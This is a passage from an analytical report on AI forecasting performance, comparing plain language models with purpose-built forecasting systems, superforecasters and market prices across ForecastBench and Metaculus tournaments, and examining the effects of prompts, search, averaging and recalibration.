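| Simulated epidemics | −0.62 |
| Linear growth with a sudden drop | +0.61 |
| COVID-19 in 60 countries | −0.54 |
| House prices in 19 US metropolitan areas, 36 months ahead | −0.67 |
| Prices in 12 episodes of hyperinflation | −0.59 |
| US measles before the vaccine, 20 weeks ahead | −0.41 |
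| Recent US influenza | +0.14 (not significant) |

Merrill and colleagues chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation series because their growth had stopped abruptly, so any model that extended the growth was bound to score worse. The measles result is stronger evidence because it covers all 1,339 usable state seasons from 1928 to 1962, including mild ones. A test within the Llama 3.1 model family also makes it unlikely that differences between developers alone explain the effect. In that test, larger size and the training that turns a raw model into an assistant both worsened forecasts of epidemics that reversed.

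In practice, forecasters usually know what their data measure. When the researchers named the country and the starting date, the correlation for COVID-19 changed from −0.49 to +0.39, perhaps because the models had read about the pandemic. For hyperinflation, naming the series made no difference. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform might stabilise Brazilian prices, but it still followed the trend, and its median forecasts were about seven million times too high. The main tests of epidemics and real-world data limited the models to minimal reasoning, but more reasoning may not solve the problem, since in the strategy game the correlation was even more negative (−0.56) among models that reasoned before answering.

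Yes-or-no benchmarks can miss this failure completely. Moving a forecast's 90th percentile from 5,000 cases to 5 million hardly changes the probability it gives to more than 1,000 cases. When Merrill and colleagues turned the same distributions into yes-or-no forecasts, the more capable models again scored better.

For such series, a lead can't be measured in months, because newer plain models are not improving on them. A correction to the upper percentiles would stay useful until a lab that builds general models noticed the problem and fixed it. Better evaluation could lead to an earlier fix. The Forecasting Research Institute planned to add questions about percentiles to ForecastBench in fall 2026.

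### Parity dates and what happened

In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues extended the ForecastBench trend line and projected parity in November 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from December 2025 to January 2028. Superforecasters expected slower progress. In a February 2026 survey discussed in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the median respondent expected AI to beat the benchmark's human baseline by 2028.

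| ForecastBench questions | Parity projected in October 2025 | Parity projected in January 2026 | First AI system level or ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| From data series | June 2026 | June 2026 | May 2026 |
| From prediction markets | March 2026 | August 2026 | July 2026 |
| All questions | November 2026 | November 2026 | July 2026 |

The overall date is later than the other two, probably because different models led on the two kinds of question and a single model has to do well on both.

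The projected dates were off by at most about four months, some too early and some too late, but this does not confirm the trend for plain models, because the top system in July came from Cassi, a startup whose software writes sub-questions, searches for news and combines the forecasts of several models. Cassi's accuracy did not differ significantly from the superforecasters' (p = 0.41). In January, one version of its system had improved its Brier score by nearly 0.01, equal to about seven months of the overall trend, just by comparing its forecasts with market prices and reconsidering large disagreements.

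Forecasters' access to market prices also makes parity on market questions harder to interpret. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) examined the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August. Of those with enough resolved market questions, 442 scored worse than the price they had been shown, and none beat it after correction for multiple comparisons. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. Much of the accuracy of both may therefore come from the market. Good Judgment complained in July that the institute's announcement of parity had not addressed copying.

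FutureEval's projected date for plain models to match the Pros, around June 2027, has not arrived. The Pros' score is 36.0, which is 16.5 points above that of Claude Opus 4.5, and at 0.9 points a month plain models would need 18 months from November 2025 to catch up. The projected date depends on where the extrapolation starts. In July 2026 Alexander estimated on Astral Codex Ten that the best purpose-built systems should score about 31, based on the trend line plus nine months of progress for their scaffolds. This implies that the line stood at about 23, and from there plain models would reach 36 in autumn 2027. The Pros' score may also change, because Metaculus calculates it as a running average over all the questions the Pros have shared with bots.

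### What else the trends may contain

General capability scaling may not account for all of the steady rise in forecasting scores, because the laboratories that build general models may already train them on forecasting questions. Few of these laboratories publish enough about their training for outsiders to tell. At least two, xAI and Google DeepMind, are interested enough in the results to submit systems to ForecastBench. If such training is common, part of the improvement in "plain" models comes from dedicated forecasting work inside the laboratories.

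Newer models are also trained on more recent data. ForecastBench gives its plain models no news, so some of their improvement may come from fresher information rather than better judgment. FutureEval reduces this problem by providing news articles and leaving out forecasts made after a model's first year.

The cleanest test would be to train two copies of the same model, one with forecasting questions and one without. For leading models, only a general laboratory could do this. Without such a test, the rate of improvement from scaling alone is unknown. If, for example, a third of the 0.9 points a month came from forecasting work inside the laboratories, scaling alone would add 0.6 points a month, and an 8-point gain would equal about 13 months of scaling instead of nine.

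The lower rate is the right one for judging how much all dedicated work adds, both inside and outside the laboratories. An outside funder should still use the full 0.9 points a month, because the laboratories would continue their own forecasting work without the grant.

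## Purpose-built forecasters against plain models in live tournaments

Expressing a scaffold's benefit in months requires knowing how fast plain models improve and how far purpose-built systems are ahead of them. The best public evidence on the size of that lead comes from live tournaments, where all entrants forecast the same events before they happen. This prevents a system from scoring well because it had access to reports of the outcome, which can happen accidentally in a backtest.

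### How Metaculus compares them

Metaculus enters plain bots in tournaments against bots from startups, students and hobbyists. It entered 11 in early 2025 and 65 in spring 2026. These bots all use the same 30-line prompt, do one news search and combine five forecasts, so they differ mainly in the model they run. Metaculus leaves them unchanged all season, while outside developers can rewrite their bots' prompts, add sources or switch to a newer model at any time.

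A bot's rank reflects its reliability as well as its judgment, because the rankings use total peer score and a bot earns nothing on questions it misses. This helps the plain bots, which rarely break down. In spring 2026 the best of them answered 295 of the 297 scored questions, according to Metaculus. FutureSearch's bot answered only 51 and came 41st, although its average score would have put it in the top five. Nostreambot, one of the best bots with public code, lost about 150 points by missing ten questions and another 80 by getting the units wrong on one (Metaculus, 2026).

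### From "models matter more than prompts" to a role for scaffolds

| Season | Rank of the best plain bot | Rank as a share of the field |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | 4th of 55 | 7% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 6th of 44 | 14% |
| First quarter of 2025 | 1st of 45 | 2% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 2nd of 96 | 2% |
| Fall 2025 | 14th of 134 | 10% |
| Spring 2026 | 18th of 173 | 10% |

A plain bot running OpenAI's o1 won the tournament in early 2025. Wilson and Bash, who analysed that season for Metaculus, concluded that the underlying model mattered most and that prompts and other infrastructure added only marginal gains. One developer told them about quitting after nine months because a single call to the newest model forecast better than the developer's own system. In the next season, a plain bot running o3 came second, and Metaculus concluded that "Models matter more than prompts".

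Both analyses also mention that most outside developers avoided o1 and o3 because of the cost. The plain bots therefore had better models than most of their opponents. Mantic, the best outside entrant in early 2025, came third with o3-mini, a cheaper and weaker model than o1. The bot that narrowly beat plain o3 in the next season combined five final forecasts, only one of which came from o3.

The o1 bot's victory also depended on the kinds of questions asked. Metaculus had just added numeric and multiple-choice questions, and when Wilson and Bash counted only the yes-or-no questions, outside bots took the top places. Some rivals may not have adapted to the new formats yet.

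One entrant that season, twsummerbot, allows a more direct comparison because it used GPT-4o for both its research and its final forecasts. It came eighth with an average of 5.5 peer points, while Metaculus's plain GPT-4o bot came 44th with −5.5. The scaffold apparently added 11 points, and the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap (0.4 to 10.6 for twsummerbot, −9.6 to −1.5 for the plain bot). But Wilson and Bash picked twsummerbot out of 11 survey responses because its result was so unusual. Most other prize winners either scored only slightly higher than the plain bot with the same model or mixed several models, which made comparison difficult.

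By fall 2025 most of the surveyed developers had switched to frontier models, and the best plain bot dropped to 14th. A Metaculus bot with the same simple design but a more thorough news search came tenth. In *FutureEval Forecasting Bot-Maker Survey*, grace_mclain (2026) concluded from the answers of 39 developers that the choice of scaffold makes a much larger difference once everyone uses frontier models. Spring 2026 was the first time no Metaculus bot reached the top ten. Metaculus concluded that models had become clearly better at using scaffolds since the fall.

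The rankings support a weaker conclusion. Plain bots lost their high places when their opponents began using equally good models, which would have happened even if scaffolds had not improved. Twsummerbot's 11 points suggest that a good scaffold could already add as much in early 2025 as the best ones did later. The best plain bot ranked 14th of 134 bots in the fall and 18th of 173 in the spring, about the same position relative to the size of the field.

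Metaculus's own bots make up a large part of the field, so these counts include only outside entrants. None of the 34 outside bots beat the best plain bot in early 2025, one of 54 did the following season, and 17 of 111 did in spring 2026. By then Metaculus had also entered more plain bots, which made it more likely that one would do well by luck. Purpose-built bots have clearly pulled ahead since mid-2025, but about 85% of outside bots still scored below the best plain bot, so building a scaffold does not in itself give a developer a lead.

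The relation between the hours developers put into their bots and the bots' results changed in a similar way. In early 2025, developers who reported more hours tended to rank worse (a correlation of 0.43 between hours and rank number, among 11 respondents). In fall 2025, hours had almost no correlation with score (0.08). In spring 2026, more hours went with higher scores (0.32), according to Metaculus' *What AI forecasting strategy works best*. None of this is strong evidence, because the first sample was tiny and the spring 2026 correlation is not statistically significant after correction for the 33 traits that Metaculus tested.

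### Where the nine months come from

The nine-month estimate comes from the fall 2025 season, when the top five purpose-built bots running GPT-5 beat Metaculus's plain GPT-5 bot by 5 to 11 peer points per question. At an improvement rate of 0.9 points a month, that lead equals roughly six to twelve months of progress. Metaculus adds that a scaffold helps this much only when it is used with the right model.

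The two figures can be divided because they are on nearly the same scale. The 0.9 comes from head-to-head scores between models. When two bots in a field of N answer the same question, the difference between their peer scores is their head-to-head score multiplied by N / (N − 1). With 134 bots, that factor changes the score by less than 1%.

This holds only within a single table. In spring 2026, for example, the plain GPT-5.1 bot averaged 11.3 points in a table of only plain bots, while GreeneiBot2, the tournament winner, averaged 18.9 against the whole field. The 7.6-point difference does not measure GreeneiBot2's lead, because the two scores are relative to different opponents.

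The full table allows a minimum estimate of the top bots' lead over GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 came 18th, so its total was below the tenth-place bot's 3,750 points. It answered 295 questions, so it averaged less than 12.7 points per question. The top five bots averaged between 16.0 and 18.9, so each was at least 3.3 points ahead of GPT-5.1, and the winner was at least 6.2 ahead. At 0.9 points a month, these are leads of at least 3.7 and 6.9 months. These figures are approximate because the bots missed different questions.

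In both the fall and spring results, the best purpose-built bots were therefore several months ahead of plain models. It is much less certain that their scaffolds accounted for the whole lead.

#### Picking the winners afterwards

Metaculus chose the top five bots after seeing the results, and bots that finish at the top have usually been lucky as well as good. The 95% confidence intervals of the top ten bots in spring were about 8.5 points wide on average, which implies a standard error of 2.2 points. If 20 bots were equally good and had independent errors of this size, the five highest scorers would average 2.6 points above their true level. The actual bias is probably smaller, because bots that answer the same questions share some of their luck.

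Subtracting the full 2.6 points from a gain of 8 leaves 5.4 points, or six months. This is closer to the gain users could expect if they had to choose a bot before the season. A fairer test would be to pick bots on one set of questions and score them on another, as Metaculus does when it selects the bot team that competes against the Pros.

#### Newer models inside the scaffolds

The fall comparison partly controls for the model, because the five bots and the plain bot all ran GPT-5, though developers could combine it with other models. The spring rankings don't control for the model, since nine of the ten highest-scoring outside developers who answered the survey used GPT-5.4 in their final forecasts, while the best plain bot ran GPT-5.1 all season.

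GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025 and the season ended in mid-April, so GPT-5.4 was at most about five months newer than GPT-5.1. At the trend rate, five months bring an improvement of 4.5 points, which is more than the minimum lead of some of the top five bots. A user could have gotten that improvement by switching to the newer plain model, so it should not count as a gain from the scaffold.

It is unclear how much GPT-5.4 itself helped. Using it had the strongest correlation with score of any trait in the survey (0.42), but this was not significant after correction for the number of tests. Developers who switch quickly to a new model may also be more careful in other ways. The release date of a bot's final model correlated only weakly with its score (0.14).

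#### More computation and better number formats

Purpose-built bots also use more computation on each question. In fall 2025, prize winners averaged 28 model calls per question, compared with 7 for the other respondents. The plain bots take five samples. Some of the scaffolds' benefit may therefore come from extra computation, which anyone could buy without much special software.

Another part comes from the way bots express numeric forecasts. They submit a whole probability distribution through software, while people draw theirs on a screen. Some developers noticed that when the answer could only be a whole number, such as the number of aircraft Airbus would deliver in a month, Metaculus also accepted probability on the decimals in between. They put all their probability in spikes on the whole numbers, which raised their scores without any better knowledge of aircraft deliveries. Metaculus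 changed the question type when it discovered this. Numeric questions made up 31% of the spring tournament, so a bot that handles distributions carefully can gain a good deal over the standard prompt, though some of that gain comes from useful engineering rather than foresight.

#### An uncertain monthly rate

The estimate is also sensitive to the 0.9 figure. On Metaculus's leaderboard of general models, Claude Opus 4.5 scores almost six points more than GPT-5, which came out three months earlier. A user who switched to it in November 2025 would have gained as much as some of the top five scaffolds added in the fall. By that comparison, the scaffolds were worth three months of model progress rather than nine.

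But Claude Opus 4.5 did not make the top twelve plain bots in the spring tournament, which GPT-5.1 led by more than two points. If two measurements of the same models can differ this much, a lead calculated from one season could easily be wrong by several months. It is better to divide by the trend over many releases than by the gap between any two models, but that trend does not predict how soon a plain model will match a particular scaffold.

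Six months is therefore a better central estimate than nine for a leading bot chosen in advance, and Alexander gave the same figure in November 2026. Anything from three months to a year would fit the tournament results. The gains do not appear to be disappearing, since purpose-built bots led in early 2025, fall 2025 and spring 2026. But each season's lead comes from a different set of bots, so the results can't be used to determine whether a given scaffold's benefit grew or shrank as models improved.

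### Why the matches against professionals don't settle it

The tournament results changed most in the matches between the bot team and the Pros. For the team, Metaculus picks the ten bots that did best on questions the Pros don't answer. It then compares the team's combined forecast with the Pros' combined forecast on the questions both groups answer.

| Season | Bot team's head-to-head score | 95% confidence interval |
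|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

The summer 2026 interval is calculated from the p-value Wilson gives for that season. It is wider than the spring interval, so the summer result is less precise, even though it is closer to zero. The change between the two seasons could easily be due to chance (p = 0.784).

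The bot team gained almost 19 points between mid-2025 and spring 2026. The midpoints of these seasons are about nine months apart, and at 0.9 points a month, plain models would have gained eight or nine points in that time. The other ten can't be credited to scaffolds. Many developers switched from cheaper models to frontier models between the two seasons, so the models inside their bots probably improved by more than nine months of general progress. The team was also chosen from a larger field of 111 outside bots, up from 54.

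Changes in the mix of question types explain little of the gain. In mid-2025 the bots did worst on multiple-choice questions, which became rarer. But if the team had kept its mid-2025 scores for each type of question and faced the spring 2026 mix, its average would only have risen from −20.0 to −18.7. The largest gains were on multiple-choice questions, from −32.9 to −5.0, and on numeric questions, from −23.2 to +3.5. These comparisons are rough because the spring matches had only 9 multiple-choice and 27 numeric questions. Better models or better software for building distributions could have caused these gains.

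After mid-2025 Metaculus suggested that the Pros had also improved, by practising together and using better AI tools for research, although the Pros themselves thought the teamwork had helped more than the tools. The bots' score of −1.25 is relative to the Pros, so it also depends on any improvement in the Pros' forecasting.

The bot team's membership is more informative. Three of its ten members in mid-2025 were Metaculus's own plain bots, and in spring 2026 none were. Individual rankings on the questions that bots and Pros both answered shifted the same way. In early 2025 and again in mid-2025, the best plain bot came 11th, behind the ten Pros and ahead of every other bot. In spring 2026, at least ten outside bots finished ahead of every plain bot. The bots that caught up with the Pros were therefore purpose-built, but many also ran newer models than the plain bots did.

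A user also can't buy a team of ten bots from one developer. In spring, the top bot alone scored −4.5 against the Pro team, while combinations of two to ten bots scored around −2. Adding many weak bots made the team worse. In summer 2026, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1, compared with −0.26 for a team of the best ten.

### Plain and purpose-built bots in the Metaculus Cup

According to Astral Codex Ten, Preseen's bot came third in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup. Metaculus's plain Claude Sonnet 4.5 bot came 33rd of 1,130 participants, but that rank overstates its performance because many participants answer only a few questions. Among the 54 who answered more than three-quarters of the questions, it also came 33rd, in the bottom half.

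On 20 August, partway through the summer Cup, the purpose-built bot laertes was first on the leaderboard that de Neufville published. Two human forecasters came next, followed by purpose-built bots from Cassi and Mantic in fourth and fifth place.

These placings fit the tournament results, but they add little precision. Metaculus ran one or two plain bots in each Cup rather than dozens, so its spring entry may not have been the best plain model available. A single question can also move a bot several places. In early 2025, one of the Cup's questions was how Metaculus's o1 bot would rank. The bot forecast its rank much better than the other participants did, and its score on that question lifted it from 34th to 25th.

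### ForecastBench in July 2026

ForecastBench offers a check with different questions and entrants. Its tournament leaderboard allows search tools, extra training, combinations of models and any other aid. Cassi's system led in July 2026, with entries from xAI and Google DeepMind close behind. The Forecasting Research Institute could not statistically distinguish those entries from superforecasters either (p = 0.15 and 0.16 for xAI's and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's).

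Cassi used a general architecture much like its January one, with better handling of information and data sources. Its closest rivals came from companies that build general models. This could mean that such a company needs little dedicated work to match a specialist, but the leaderboard isn't enough to confirm this. xAI's earlier entry used search and combined several forecasts, so these companies' entries should not count as plain models.

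The projected date of parity with superforecasters gives a rough estimate of Cassi's lead. The trend for leading models pointed to November 2026, and the Cassi system on the July leaderboard dates from 10 May, which puts Cassi about six months ahead. But the confidence interval for the projected date was about two years wide, and the trend includes models that had market prices in their prompts, so the agreement with the tournament estimates may be a coincidence.

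#### How much comes from the market price

On market questions, entrants on the tournament leaderboard see the market price or the crowd's forecast from ten days before their own forecast is due. Dominus compared entrants' scores with the score for copying that figure. Scores are on the Brier Index, where perfect forecasts score 100 and always answering 50% scores 50.

| Forecaster on market questions | Brier Index, August 2026 |
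|---|---|
| ForecastBench's plain models without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Cassi scored 8.5 points more than the plain models that saw the market price. A one-line program that submitted the price unchanged would have gained 2.8 of those points. The other 5.7 include the benefits of Cassi's scaffold, of news, which the plain models lack, and of newer models. The plain models' figures are medians over 30 runs, many with older models, so the table can't show how much Cassi's scaffold would add to the best plain model of 2026. It does show that the price helps more on market questions than everything else Cassi has, since giving it to a plain model raised the score by about 16 points.

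No entrant reliably beats the market price after correction for multiple tests, but Dominus thinks it fair to skip the correction for Cassi and the superforecasters, because other people had singled them out before the analysis. Without it, both beat the market price (p = 0.004 for Cassi and 0.017 for the superforecasters), even though the benchmark uses the price on the due date, which reflects ten more days of news than the price in the prompt.

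This argument is stronger for the superforecasters than for Cassi. The institute had singled out Cassi because it was leading on market questions, and much of the data in the August test would already have contributed to that lead. Testing a leader on the same results that put it ahead does not remove the effect of luck. Dominus also calculates that if the 90 entrants not clearly worse than the market had no real advantage over it, about two would appear to beat it by chance, and two do. Cassi may well improve on market prices, but confirming this would require testing it on new questions.

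Good Judgment supported its complaint about copying by citing a Financial Times backtest of an AI forecasting system on US Federal Reserve decisions, starting in November 2024. The AI only matched the market, and its explanations sometimes mentioned heavy reliance on market-based trackers. Good Judgment says its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions, for instance by giving 100% to a rate cut in September 2025 while the market stayed in the low 90s. One correct forecast of 100% is weak evidence for that claim, but the backtest illustrates how a system can look accurate while contributing little of its own.

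#### A human baseline from 2024

Good Judgment's other main objection is that the human scores are out of date. Thirty-nine superforecasters answered ForecastBench's questions in July 2024, and the institute has compared every later AI system with those forecasts. They worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers, whereas Good Judgment's superforecasters normally discuss questions and revise their forecasts. The company cites a randomised trial in which teams outperformed individuals. The institute uses the group's median forecast, which is usually more accurate than a typical individual's but doesn't provide the benefits of discussion.

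The superforecasters and the AI systems also answered different questions. Only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions have resolved, while some AI entrants have thousands. Dominus checked whether the superforecasters' questions were easier or harder and found that correcting for this would improve their score by only 0.0006 Brier points, but the small number of resolved questions remains a problem.

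The superforecasters' published Brier Index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts had not changed. The index depends on how hard the whole pool of market questions is, and the pool had become harder. An AI system's score from August therefore can't be compared with a human score from April.

The institute accepts most of these limits. It warns that its statistical adjustment becomes less reliable as the human forecasts age and that the results may shift as more questions resolve. It also says the overlapping confidence intervals indicate that AI has matched human forecasters rather than surpassed them. It planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026.

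A better human baseline would settle whether AI has caught up with people, but it would hardly change the estimate of what scaffolds add, because Cassi's and the plain models' scores are adjusted for the same pool of questions, regardless of how well the superforecasters did in 2024.

#### Questions without a market price

ForecastBench's other questions come from data series and have no market price to copy. In July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on these questions on the institute's preliminary leaderboard, which lists systems about ten days after they enter. Until shortly before then, only one entry, from Google DeepMind, had done so. Entries from the startup Torchcast took the top three places. Torchcast combines several agents, models it has trained itself and commercial models.

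Torchcast's lead may come partly from its scaffold, its training or the models it buys. The institute also points out that these questions suit AI systems in general, because looking up a lot of data and working out base rates helps to answer them. The jump from one entry to 17 within a short time suggests that many developers, using different methods, crossed the human baseline at about the same time. Better general models available to all of them could explain this, and so could the spread of similar techniques.

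## Experiments on prompts, search, ensembles and recalibration

Tournaments compare complete systems, which makes it hard to tell which part of a scaffold improves the score. Controlled experiments change one part at a time and keep the model and the questions the same. Most of these experiments are backtests, and the newest models tested so far date from early 2026.

### Prompts

The easiest part of a scaffold to change is the wording of the prompt, which can, for example, tell the model to start from base rates or argue both sides. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* that such changes are unlikely to improve forecasts much.

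In 2025, Wilson ran an automated search for better forecasting prompts for Metaculus. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 25 prompts, and a program tested each one on 112 Metaculus questions, supplying recent news with the questions. Gemini then rewrote and combined the five best prompts to produce 25 more, and the program continued until it had tested 100. Wilson ran the best few on 230 other questions and compared them with the standard prompt used by Metaculus's plain bots.

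The questions were still open, so there were no outcomes to score against. Wilson treated the Metaculus community's forecast as the true probability instead:

expected score = 100 × [c(1 + log₂ p) + (1 − c)(1 + log₂(1 − p))]

where c is the community's probability and p is the model's. A model that always says 50% scores 0. Copying the community would have earned 38.8 on the test questions, the highest possible score.

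| Model | Standard prompt | Best new prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | −6.4 | 11.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.0 | 21.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20.3 | 18.1 |

The weakest model gained the most, and the strongest gained nothing. Only the result for GPT-4.1-nano was statistically significant. The prompts found for GPT-4.1 also helped o4-mini, another OpenAI model, but they made Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1 worse. A developer who tunes a prompt for one model may therefore have to tune it again when switching to another.

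The improvement for GPT-4.1 did not carry over to a live tournament in fall 2025. According to Metaculus, a GPT-4.1 bot with the optimised prompt averaged 2.76 points per question, while an otherwise identical bot with the standard prompt averaged 4.71. Each answered about 350 questions.

The scoring method may be the cause. If the community forecast is 70%, a bot that forecasts 90% has an expected score of −10.3, while a bot that forecasts 70% has an expected score of 11.9. A prompt that makes a model agree with the crowd therefore scores well on this test even when the crowd is wrong. Metaculus lists other possible causes, such as out-of-date community forecasts and using one forecast per question in the test but five in the tournament.

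Luck may also have played a part, since two points is a small difference for one season. In spring 2026, a GPT-4.1 bot with an optimised prompt came seventh among the 65 bots that Metaculus ran itself, slightly ahead of the plain GPT-5.2 bot at its standard setting, so it is unclear whether the optimised prompt helps or hurts GPT-4.1. The evidence is more consistent for stronger models, and Metaculus's other research also suggests that prompts matter less as models improve.

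### The AIA Forecaster

The most detailed tests of the other parts come from a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater, which Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, took apart piece by piece. It answers a yes-or-no question in four steps:

1. Ten copies of OpenAI's o3 research the question separately. Each writes its own search queries, reads the results, decides what to look up next and gives a probability.
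2. The software averages the ten probabilities.
3. Another model, called the supervisor, reads the ten explanations, identifies disagreements and runs further searches to settle them, for example by checking a base rate. It then gives its own forecast and says how confident it is. This forecast replaces the average only if the confidence is high.
4. A formula moves the result away from 50%, because language models tend to be too cautious.

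On 498 ForecastBench questions from July 2024, the system's Brier score was 0.108, compared with 0.111 for the median superforecaster forecast and 0.122 for o3 alone. Its lead over o3 is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0025), though its lead over the superforecasters could easily be (p = 0.15). On a harder set of 1,610 forecasts about prediction-market questions, the system scored 0.126 and o3 scored 0.132, both worse than the market price at 0.111.

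The next table gives the effect of each step on the 498 ForecastBench questions.

| Change | Brier score before | Brier score after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding one round of searches | 0.1230 | 0.1174 | 0.0056 |
| Letting the model direct its own searches | 0.1174 | 0.1140 | 0.0034 |
| Averaging ten forecasts instead of using one | 0.1182 | 0.1140 | 0.0042 |
| Adding the supervisor to the average | 0.1140 | 0.1125 | 0.0015 |
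| Recalibrating the average | 0.1140 | 0.1076 | 0.0064 |

These gains overlap, so they can't be added up. They also can't be converted into months of progress using the yearly rate of improvement on ForecastBench, because that rate comes from difficulty-adjusted scores on a different set of questions.

### Search

A model's training data end at a certain date, so it needs search to get information about more recent events. In a single-pass search, the model writes a few queries at the start (three in this experiment), and the software pastes the results into the prompt. In an agentic search, the model reads the first results before it writes the next query. For example, if an article mentions that a court will rule on Thursday, the model can look up the court's earlier rulings.

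Alur and colleagues tested single-pass and agentic search with two commercial search services. Agentic search improved the Brier score by 0.0034 over single-pass search with each service. The choice of service mattered slightly more, and single-pass search with the weaker service was hardly better than no search (0.1217 against 0.1230). This may explain why some earlier studies, including the original ForecastBench paper, found no benefit from search.

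Those studies also gave models the market price, which already reflects much of the news. On the 76 questions from prediction markets, showing the price to a model without search closed 42% of the gap to agentic search. Alur and colleagues conclude that the market price makes search much less important, but their figures don't fully support this, because search improved the score by 0.031 without the price and by 0.028 with it.

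Search made a far larger difference in a live test. Over a week in August 2025, Alur and colleagues ran the system on open prediction markets, with and without search, and hid the market prices from it. On the 64 markets that closed by 26 August, the system scored 0.100 with search and 0.361 without, which is much worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. The market price scored 0.111, but 64 questions are too few to show whether the system or the market forecasts better.

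Search was probably so valuable in this test because the markets closed within days, which meant the latest news often decided them, and because o3's training data were more than a year old. A better general model would still have needed search, since better reasoning can't make up for recent news missing from the training data.

But most of this benefit does not depend on dedicated forecasting work. Metaculus's plain bots already get a news summary, and anyone can use commercial search services. In spring 2026, Metaculus ran eleven DeepSeek-R1 bots that differed only in how they searched. The best bot, which used Perplexity's Sonar Pro, averaged 3.5 points, and the one with AskNews averaged 3.2. Their confidence intervals overlapped widely, and the AskNews bot was not clearly better than the bot that did no research. This is hard to reconcile with the live result for o3, although DeepSeek-R1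 is an older model and may have made poor use of what it found. In similar comparisons over three seasons in 2025, no service was consistently ahead.

The agentic method is the part that does come from scaffold design, and general models are learning it. Their developers now offer built-in web search, and training can improve how the models search. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, trained the open-weight model GLM-4.5-Air to search and forecast in one process, and it then outperformed several forecasting scaffolds. They swapped evidence between the trained and untrained versions and found that training had improved both the model's choice of evidence and the probabilities it drew from that evidence.

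### Leaks in backtests

Search also makes backtests less trustworthy, because date filters let through old pages that publishers have since updated. When Alur and colleagues asked one service about the fashion company Tapestry and allowed only information from before 21 July 2024, the answer included the company's share price on 23 July 2025.

They had a second model look for leaks, then checked 502 search results by hand, and estimate that 1.65% of results contained later information. Removing every flagged response raised the Brier score only from 0.1159 to 0.1161. Counting each question with five or more flags as a 50% guess raised it to 0.1166. The second model missed 9 of the 25 leaks in the hand-checked sample, so some leaks remained after the removal. But the effect looks small compared with most of the gains in the table.

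Leaks invalidated the result for another model. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored 0.108 on the prediction-market questions, better than every other model and the market. However, Alur and colleagues found that 17% of its news queries had returned later information, which affected 57% of the questions. A developer using this backtest to choose a model would therefore have selected the one that was best at finding leaks.

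Comparisons between scaffolds can go wrong in the same way. A system that makes more searches is more likely to come across the answer, so a backtest may exaggerate the value of agentic search. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, used four defences. The search engine filtered by date, a second model removed suspicious results, data tools stopped at the forecast date, and the software blocked websites that would reveal the outcome. An audit still found information from after the forecast date in 1.5% of the remaining search results.

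### Averaging and supervisors

The same model can give quite different answers to the same question, because it happens to search for different things or give more weight to a different fact. Averaging removes part of this variation. Suppose one run says 40%, another says 80%, and the event happens. Their Brier scores are 0.36 and 0.04, an average of 0.20. The average forecast, 60%, scores 0.16. The gain of 0.04 would be the same if the event had not happened, because it depends only on how far apart the forecasts are:

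average Brier score of the runs − Brier score of the average forecast = variance of the forecasts

Averaging therefore beats picking one run at random for any model. It helps less when the runs agree, and it can't correct an error they all make. Alur and colleagues found that most of the benefit came from the first five runs. Taking the median of ten runs, or averaging them without the highest and lowest, worked about as well as the simple average.

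Purpose-built systems have no special advantage here, since Metaculus's plain bots also combine five forecasts.

A supervisor is meant to do better than an average by working out which forecasts are right. Alur and colleagues first had a model read the ten forecasts and give its own estimate without further research. This scored worse than the average (0.1168 against 0.1140) because the model gave too much weight to unusual forecasts. Asking it to pick the best of the ten was worse still (0.1191). Only a supervisor that could run new searches beat the average (0.1125).

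That gain of 0.0015 is fragile. Alur and colleagues report two scores for a single forecast on these questions, 0.1182 and 0.1199, which differ by 0.0017, more than the supervisor's gain. On the prediction-market questions, the system scored slightly better without the supervisor (0.1242) than with it (0.1258). Murphy tried a similar supervisor in preliminary tests on ForecastBench questions, and it did worse than a simple average.

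### Recalibration

If events that a bot gives an 80% chance actually happen 90% of the time, its forecasts are too cautious, and a formula can correct them without any new research. The usual method is Platt scaling. In its simplest form it raises the odds to a power a:

new odds = (old odds)ᵃ

The full version can also shift all forecasts up or down. Its settings usually come from the forecaster's past results, but Alur and colleagues used a fixed value, a = √3 (about 1.73), from earlier theoretical work.

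A forecast of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. Raising those odds to the power 1.73 makes them about 11 to 1, a probability of 92%. A forecast of 60% becomes 67%, and 50% stays the same. If the event happens, moving from 80% to 92% improves the Brier score from 0.04 to 0.007. If it doesn't happen, the score worsens from 0.64 to 0.84. The correction improves the average score only if events that the bot puts at 80% happen more than about 86% of the time, halfway between the two forecasts.

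Alur and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback makes models hedge, and they found that changing the prompt did little to stop it. A recalibration formula improved their Brier score by 0.0064, the largest gain from any single step in the table. Fitting the formula's settings to other ForecastBench questions improved the score by 0.0069, while fitting them to a different question set improved it by only 0.0036. A correction fitted to one set of questions may therefore lose about half its benefit on another.

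Metaculus tested Platt scaling on the forecasts that bots made in the first half of 2025. It improved Brier scores by an average of 0.016 on yes-or-no questions and 0.005 on multiple-choice questions, and both gains were statistically significant.

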